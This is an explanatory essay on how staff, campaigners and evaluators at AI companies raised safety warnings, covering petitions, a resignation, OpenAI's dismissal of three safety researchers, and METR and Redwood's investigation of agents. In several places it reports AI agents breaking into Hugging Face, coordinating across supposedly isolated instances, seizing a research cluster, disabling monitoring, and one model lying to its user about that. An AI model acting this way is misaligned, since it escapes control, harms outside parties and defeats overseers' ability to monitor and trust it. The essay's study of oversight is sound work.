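Signing "Pacing the Frontier" carried very little risk at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the petition, and a company can hardly dismiss someone for signing a statement it supports. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the simple model of acting, q was close to zero, so a researcher with $3 million in unvested equity could sign even if he expected the petition to achieve little.

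Some signers still hid their names. On 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, showed 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, or about 24%. These signers may have feared their managers, strangers online or a future employer.

"Right to Warn" had demanded that companies give up some of their power over staff. "Pacing the Frontier" instead addressed the US government and asked nothing of employers. If governments slowed every company together, none would lose customers to a rival that kept going. A researcher could therefore sign the petition without asking colleagues to accept a loss that only their company would bear.

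The wording made it easy for people with different beliefs to sign, and the total counts all their signatures equally. Thezvi points out that the text called for preparing to slow down, which someone could support without wanting to slow down yet. Among the signatories, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether slowing would ever be necessary but thought there had to be a plan. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive it.

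Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the petition played down the danger. He suspected the public would read "emerging risks" as models breaking out of tests, while many signers meant machines replacing humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was the right choice, because a blunter text would have had fewer signers.

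Signing a petition can help solve the coordination problem even when it carries little risk for the signer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the petition would help establish common knowledge. An engineer who had worried alone could now see hundreds of colleagues' names, including some of his managers', but he couldn't tell how many of them would support delaying their own company's next release.

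### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, signed the petition in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

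In a post on X, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but were racing to build powerful AI first because they thought nobody else would do so as responsibly. If he was right, researchers at the two companies held different beliefs but acted in much the same way.

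Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff there had to stay for six before any equity vested. He told Axios that he had left with no Anthropic equity, though he still held equity in OpenAI, and that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, presumably had vested shares when they left.

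The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $4 million and vested evenly over four years, an eighth of it would have vested two months later, in November. Leaving in September would then have cost him $500,000 compared with leaving in November, and $4 million compared with staying for four years. He also gave up his salary, but a researcher with his experience could probably find another well-paid job.

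An outside evaluator's work seems to have influenced him. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out two weeks before he resigned. He called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This is one of the clearest known cases of a company researcher making a real sacrifice after reading outside evidence. But the evidence concerned a rival's model, and he was already worried enough to have signed the petition. He told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that his decision was mostly gradual and emotional, and that eventually something "snapped".

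He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. An internal reporting channel would have been little use to him, because he had no misconduct to report.

### What his colleagues did next

Coxon was relatively junior, and his post gained attention after a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, responded to it, according to KEYT. Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they posted.

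Many people inside the companies already agreed with Coxon. In a group chat quoted by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Coxon's post and the replies made this agreement public, which in theory makes it safer for the next person to speak. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon posted similar fears under their own names.

Some employees went further and urged executives to pause development. Six of the dozen employees The New York Times spoke to at several companies described such appeals. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aimed to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. She encouraged people to think about leaving, but also about the leverage they had if they stayed.

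The Coalition's membership isn't public, and it isn't known to have changed any company's decision. Unlike a petition to the government, though, it could organise a joint threat like the one OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to bring back Altman.

The staff's effect on their employers' conduct is hard to judge. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. But Amodei had already signed the July petition, and OpenAI had a serious security incident to deal with. OpenAI paused training later in September, after another of its models had gained unauthorised internet access. Pressure from staff may have made that decision easier, but it was not the only cause.

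### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers believe it dismissed them because of their work on safety.

All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible to people. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers can check these steps for signs of deception, but companies might get better performance from designs that write out less of the reasoning. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a paper with co-authors from several companies on preserving this visibility.

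Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what followed. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less visible designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then, with OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, gave him a version without company secrets.

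Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked to meet the three researchers, among others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

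The reasons that the researchers say they heard differ from person to person.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
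| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, later asked OpenAI to remove the access, and opened one sensitive email by mistake |

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed deny leaking confidential information, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Greenblatt also denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Wang says she reported her mistake to the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

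OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with the outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which leaves it unclear what the company did object to.

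The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Neither disputes that the three had argued openly for more safety work, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that contact with outsiders was part of the investigation. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, keep models' reasoning visible, and let staff discuss safety openly with outside experts.

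### Judging the two accounts

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing details about former employees, as thezvi concedes, but without them no one can check its claim. The researchers have described their conduct in detail, but naturally in the way that favours them most.

Signing the petition doesn't seem to have put people's jobs at risk. Even if all three dismissed employees signed it, 391 other OpenAI signers were not dismissed with them. The three stood out more for their close contact with outsiders than for holding alarming opinions.

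Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The best test would be to compare the researchers with other OpenAI employees who messaged outsiders on Signal but didn't press for safety measures, though no such comparison is public. The researchers' account would become much more plausible if OpenAI only warned those employees, and OpenAI's account would if it dismissed them too.

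In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had taken security concerns to the board. Both disputes involved people who worried about safety, talked to outsiders and disagreed with OpenAI about what counted as confidential. The two cases suggest that this combination is risky for employees, but they can't show OpenAI's motive.

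The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is right. Suppose a researcher with $3 million in unvested equity used to think that answering an outside evaluator's questions carried a 1% chance of dismissal, and now thinks it is 5%. In the simple model, the expected cost rises from $30,000 to $150,000. The increase comes from his beliefs about the rules, so a legitimate but unexplained dismissal could have the same effect as a retaliatory one.

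Korbak says that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and frightened people would be the most likely to contact him. OpenAI could reduce the fear with little effort by publishing clear rules for contact with outsiders, as the three asked. Anthropic had already told its staff what they could share with METR and what they had to withhold, such as the internal designs of its models.

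In the missing-log case, the evaluator should consider the company researcher's position at the company as well as his opinion. She could ask which channel his employer has approved, use only that one, and tell him she doesn't need to know how the model works internally. This might slow the conversation, but the company would have less reason to treat it as a leak.

### Later developments

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. By late October, OpenAI had not done so and had promised further partnerships. But its pilot with METR and Redwood had taken place earlier in the year, so it is weak evidence of how freely staff would speak to evaluators after the dismissals.

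OpenAI later accused the three of a "pattern of misconduct" but still gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. By then, Balesni had become less certain about the company's motive. Part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dispute.

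OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. This is almost exactly the fault in the missing-log case, and the three researchers' work was meant to help people detect such behaviour.

### The split that Axios described

People inside the companies kept talking to journalists after the dismissals, but mostly anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

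Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that leaders would choose profits over safety. This seems to contradict Marks's claim that senior staff are the most concerned. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant executives. Alternatively, executives might be just as worried but give more weight to what rivals would do if their own company stopped.

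Some leaders also supported limits. Two days before the report, Pachocki had called for limiting development of the most powerful systems until people could control them reliably, and Altman praised his proposal. The disagreement was partly about whether a company should hold back alone.

OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November and put a version of one into ChatGPT on 23 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Staff were worried about other, unreleased models, so these releases don't show that executives overruled them.

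Two dozen sources are enough to show that there was a serious debate, but not what share of employees took each side. Some of the sources may not have been employees. People who are content with their company's decisions also have less reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter.

### The people who stayed silent

About 90% of Anthropic's employees and 96% of OpenAI's didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some must have disagreed with it, while others may have been too busy, hadn't heard of it, or feared the consequences. It's equally unclear why others didn't resign with Coxon. They may have thought the danger was small, needed the money, or believed they could do more good inside.

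People who leave also differ from those who remain. Coxon was worried enough to change companies once before he resigned, so his decision is weak evidence of what a typical Anthropic researcher would do. Resignations can also make a company's staff look calmer over time. If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are very worried and 40 of them leave, the share who are very worried falls from 10% to about 6% without anyone changing their mind.

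Hardly any comparable cases from research-led organisations are public, so it is unclear how often people there make similar sacrifices. One reason may be that academics can usually warn about AI without resigning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award, both began to warn of catastrophic risk in 2023. Hinton left Google so that he could speak without worrying about the effect on the company, while Bengio kept his post at the University of Montreal. The comparison is imperfect because Hinton was 75 and said he was also ready to retire, but it suggests that whether someone has to resign to give the same warning can depend on their employer.

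Universities also have fewer secrets to protect and no shares to take away, so a dispute there is less likely to end in a dismissal over a leak. Any such dismissals may attract less attention, since few journalists follow disputes inside university departments.

Money can still raise similar suspicions at a university. In December 2023, the misinformation researcher Joan Donovan alleged that Harvard had shut down her project to protect its relationship with Meta. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged Harvard $500 million through their philanthropic organisation. Harvard denied that donors had any influence and said the project had to close because no faculty member was leading it. Donovan's work concerned social media, not dangerous AI, but much as with OpenAI's dismissals, the public evidence couldn't settle whether the employer acted because of the rule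 it cited or for financial reasons.

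## How companies answered outside campaigns and investigations

People outside an AI company have no job or shares there to lose, but they can't delay its releases. They can publish an open letter, protest outside its offices or ask to examine its records. Such campaigns usually leave a dated request, and often a dated answer, so they are better evidence of whether companies act on warnings than private conversations. They rarely show what a company's researchers believed. Campaigners rarely target universities, so there is no comparison group of research-led organisations.

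### Two statements from 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signers asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and a few researchers at DeepMind.

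No major company announced a pause. Seven weeks after the letter, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the signers wanted, but for its own reasons.

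The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, got a very different response that May to a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all signed, as did many of their staff. Signing didn't commit their companies to any action, but it created a public record of their agreement that later campaigners could quote.

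### Google's late safety report

In late August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it had made the year before at an international summit in Seoul, where companies agreed to publish information about how they test for serious risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and didn't publish a detailed safety report until late April.

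The report was already public when the lawmakers complained. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, organised their letter but chose to ask for much less than a halt.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. That November, it released Gemini 3 Pro with a safety report, which was part of what the lawmakers wanted. But it had already published a short report with another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August. Its practice had begun to improve before the lawmakers wrote, perhaps because journalists and researchers had been criticising the delay since the spring.

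### The hunger strikes

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop trying to build more powerful AI. He continued for about a month, but Anthropic didn't stop.

Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London and stopped after about a week for medical reasons. He asked for less than Reichstadter. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing the most advanced models if every other major company agreed to stop too. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike. In an interview at Davos the following January, he said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else took part, though there is no sign that the strike prompted this.

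A hunger strike shows how strongly the striker believes a warning, which may lead some researchers who walk past to take the warning more seriously. Ignoring the strike does the company almost no harm. Nobody appears to have surveyed staff at either office, so any effect on their beliefs is unknown.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) made a request that was much easier to meet. On 30 July 2025, it asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out what staff can report, to whom, and how the company will protect them. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI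 and the French developer Mistral hadn't published a policy. OpenAI, the sixth company in the campaign, had published its policy in October 2024.

AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including how it investigates reports and how staff can appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence that the system works, such as how many reports it received and what share of the people who reported later left the company. AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1.

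AIWI argued that publishing a whistleblowing policy gives away no competitive advantage, because the document contains procedures and not trade secrets. Companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs. Publishing does, however, let outsiders criticise the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* faulted OpenAI's for lacking specific protections and for sending reports to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Google may have had more to lose than most, because a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, cited by AIWI, put its whistleblowing system among the worst three.

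Anthropic was the first of the five to respond. Around December 2025, some four months after the campaign began, Transformer reported that Anthropic would probably publish its policy within days. *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026), an article in The Information, says that OpenAI updated its own policy after similar steps by Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic did publish its policy, though the exact date is unclear. AIWI's comparison table still marks only OpenAI's policy as public, but it may be out of date.

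Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral aren't known to have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't answer Transformer's questions about whether they would. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's table lists no company at Level 2.

One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, threatening legal action, after AIWI contacted it and ran a campaign asking its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

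The company may have objected more to an outsider contacting its staff than to publishing a document. In that case, it might have resisted less if AIWI had sent the same request only to management. But AIWI would then have learned nothing about what employees wanted, and employees wouldn't have known about the request.

Anthropic might have published its policy without the campaign. The Future of Life Institute called for the same thing that month in its AI Safety Index, which rates the companies. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections for AI developers' staff. Anthropic supported the law and had reason to review its policy before the law took effect. Koch nevertheless welcomed that Anthropic seemed to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. OpenAI had published its policy only after a public row over its restrictive agreements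 with staff.

Competition, which usually discourages companies from slowing down, may have encouraged better whistleblowing policies. A company loses no customers by improving its policy, and it may attract worried researchers who are choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information suggested that OpenAI's update could put pressure on other companies to follow.

### How METR and Redwood came to examine OpenAI's records

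OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR publicly urged AI companies about a week later to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how its agents had behaved.

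The record doesn't show who first suggested the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two nonprofits to do it. But the researchers arrived on the day of the announcement, under terms they had carefully negotiated with OpenAI, so the two sides were probably already talking when METR made its public appeal. OpenAI's invitation may not have been a response to that appeal.

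The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood read the agents' records only inside its San Francisco offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, although the agents' unauthorised activity had lasted about two months. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

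They received more than 1,000 long transcripts, too many to read in that time, so they used OpenAI's own models to analyse them. Wijk called this analysis "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed the models. One model the team relied on had played a minor part in the incident. The team couldn't question the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

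Even with these limits, the investigation showed how large the incident was. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The extra four days were important. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" during the visits, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. OpenAI had invited them back to fill gaps in the data behind earlier drafts, so it did grant more access when researchers could identify specific missing data.

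OpenAI could redact the report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring only about the week they examined. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July, six days after the review period ended.

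Readers disagreed about how independent the investigation was. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued against calling it independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the researchers again. OpenAI also paid for the AI analysis, which would have cost about $400,000 at list prices. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return when the first visit proved too short. Wijk and colleagues noted in the report that their work depends on good relationships with companies. That gives evaluators an incentive to go easy on a company, though this team published 91 pages of embarrassing detail.

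In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said it was responding by isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access, tightening control over the files that contain its models, and setting stricter requirements for models' behaviour during training and testing. It said it was also using far more computing power to monitor models' reasoning and had delayed some large training runs. OpenAI's technical report also describes a plan to centralise its incident response.

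Few of these changes are clearly due to METR and Redwood. OpenAI published its plans on the same day as their report, and said it was responding to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI had seen drafts of the report and may have used them. But the attack itself gave any company a strong reason to improve its security, since customers, regulators and Hugging Face were watching.

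OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier internal signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know that. An outside warning sent to the wrong team could also have failed to reach those leaders.

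### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS led another public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its attempt to gain power. At least 80 prominent people had signed at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the number at more than 1,000 six days later. (Hendrycks runs CAIS, so this is the organisers' own count.)

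The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI. They include Nate Soares, who thinks AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. When CAIS announced the statement, it accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

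The first charge has some support in Anthropic's prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic did drop its pledge to pause, but it defended that change in public, so the signers' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair. The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, but Anthropic also openly supported SB 53.

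Anthropic didn't immediately reply to The National, and the listing went ahead the next day. The signers had made no specific request that the company could have granted in a day. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged investors to think twice. They don't seem to have been put off, since Anthropic's value rose from about $1.5 trillion at the offering price to more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

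The statement could still affect Anthropic by changing who wants to work there. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who was drawn to the company by its reputation for safety, might now look elsewhere. That wouldn't necessarily make Anthropic safer, because if the most worried applicants stay away, its staff may be less likely to act on the next warning.

### Comparing the answers

The hypothesis is that companies agree to cheap, specific and checkable requests more often than they agree to slow down. The costs in this table are rough judgements because no company has published its own estimates.

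| Who asked | What they asked for | Cost to the company | Public support from its staff | What the company did | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute and signers, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | High | A few DeepMind researchers | No major company announced a pause | Not met |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Agreement that extinction risk is a global priority | Almost none | Many, including chief executives | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | Signed by publication |
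| AIWI and partners, July 2025 | Published whistleblowing policies | Low | None known | Anthropic apparently published; four others aren't known to have done so | About four months |
| AIWI and partners, July 2025 | Published results of whistleblowing systems | Low to moderate | None known | No company is known to have done so | Not met |
| 60 UK parliamentarians, August 2025 | A timetable for safety reports and details of outside testing | Low | None known | Google said it was keeping its promises, then published a report with its next flagship | About three months, for part of the request |
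| Guido Reichstadter, September 2025 | An end to Anthropic's work on more powerful AI | Very high | None known | Anthropic carried on | Not met |
| Michaël Trazzi, September 2025 | A promise by Google DeepMind to stop if every rival did | Low unless rivals agreed | None known | Hassabis later expressed support for the idea but made no formal promise | About four months |
| METR, July 2026 | Independent investigation of serious incidents | Moderate | None known at the time | OpenAI allowed a narrow investigation | About a week after disclosure |
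| Center for AI Safety and signers, November 2026 | Public rejection of Anthropic's bid for power | Unclear | No current staff among the early signers listed | Anthropic gave no immediate reply and listed its shares | No specific request to meet |

The results point weakly in the expected direction. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all declined or ignored the 2023 request to pause, and Anthropic ignored Reichstadter in 2025, so none of the five answers to requests to slow down was an agreement. The less demanding, specific requests received seven answers (five about whistleblowing policies, one about Google's safety reports and one about investigating OpenAI). Three of these were agreements, by a generous count.

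If the kind of request made no difference, the chance that all three agreements would fall among the seven cheaper requests is

(7/12) × (6/11) × (5/10) ≈ 16%

So chance could easily explain the pattern. If we include the request for whistleblowing results, which all six companies seem to have ignored, the figure rises to about 35%. These calculations also assume the answers are independent, but companies watch each other and several answers came from the same few companies.

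How much a request would burden a company seems to matter more than how specific it is. No company complied with the pause letter, which specified a period and a threshold, but three chief executives signed the statement on extinction, which was vague and required nothing of them. A light burden isn't enough, though, as most companies in AIWI's campaign didn't publish their policies. Anthropic may have published its own because it stood to gain more than the others from looking responsible.

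A company can also make a request less burdensome by granting a narrower version of it, which a count of yes and no answers would miss. OpenAI, for example, chose which week the investigators could examine, where they could read the records and what it could redact.

Companies respond more warmly to requests that they all slow down together than to requests that one slow down alone. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Such statements cost a company little while agreement is unlikely. If a joint pause would cost a company $2 billion and there is a 1% chance that all its rivals will agree, promising to join if they do has an expected cost of only $20 million.

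In the missing-log case, the evaluator would probably have more success asking the company to publish each new model's failure rate on her 500 tasks than asking it to withdraw the model. Anyone could check whether the company had published the rate, but it could publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

A campaigner might still reasonably make the harder request. If a campaign had a 20% chance of getting a company to publish its whistleblowing policy and a 0.1% chance of getting it to pause, asking for the pause would be the better choice if a pause would do more than 200 times as much good. Someone who expects human extinction could easily think it would, while someone mainly worried about retaliation against staff would ask for the policy.

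### Private requests

The table omits requests that outsiders made in private, and including them could change the success rate considerably. Suppose campaigners approach ten companies privately and six agree. The campaigners then go public against the other four, and one gives in. The public record would show a success rate of 25%, although seven of the ten companies had agreed. Private refusals can go unrecorded too, so the true rate could also be lower than the public one.

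AIWI worked both publicly and privately. If the company that sent the legal threat later improved its policy after private talks with Koch, outsiders might never know that AIWI had played a part. They would find it just as hard to trace a change to one-to-one outreach that led a researcher to persuade his manager. Companies also have a reason to present such changes as their own idea, because admitting that pressure worked would invite more of it.

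## Institutional designs and the evidence for each

An institutional design changes the rules for every later warning, whereas campaigners ask a company for one decision, which it can refuse or narrow. Examples include a hotline, a law, a team of outside evaluators working in the company's offices, and a board that can stop a release. Some designs make it safer for a researcher to act, and others give part of the decision to people who gain nothing from a release. Several were only weeks old in late 2026, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

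### Internal reporting channels

If the company researcher's manager ignores the missing-log transcripts, the researcher can fill in a web form or call a hotline, anonymously if he prefers. Someone outside his team, often a lawyer or compliance officer, decides whether to investigate, questions the people involved and takes the result to executives or the board. The report reaches someone with authority even if every team thinks the fault belongs to another, and anonymity lowers the researcher's risk of losing his job.

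OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies in a Future of Life Institute survey when Anthropic hadn't yet published its own.

| Part of the policy | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches of the company's safety framework | Covered | Covered |
| Safety concerns that break no specific rule | Covered | Covered |
| Misleading claims to outsiders about its AI | Not listed | Covered |
| Anonymous reports | Accepted, with technical protection | Accepted, with technical protection |
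| Procedure for investigating retaliation | Not listed | Included |
| Contract clauses that could deter public safety warnings | Some confidentiality clauses | None |

Anthropic's policy looks somewhat stronger, but these are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI has since revised its policy. OpenAI said it set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. It claimed to protect disclosures to a broad category of outsiders, including journalists, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. xAI's policy listed only violations of the law, so a researcher there might have no protection for reporting the missing log.

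The institute also grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, but those overall grades cover many other topics, so they are little help in comparing the two whistleblowing policies.

The best evidence that internal reporting channels work comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used records from NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting systems for many US public companies. Firms whose staff made more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and about 20% lower settlement costs.

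A high number of reports may therefore be a good sign, because it can mean that staff trust the channel. But well-run firms may both encourage reports and do less that gets them sued, in which case the channel would explain little of the difference in lawsuits. Nobody can repeat the study on AI companies until those companies publish how many reports they receive.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* describes six named people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and each case led to some change at the company. These cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because a concern that a company settled quietly would never have become public. The initiative also chose the six from more than 70 examples, so cases that changed nothing may be missing.

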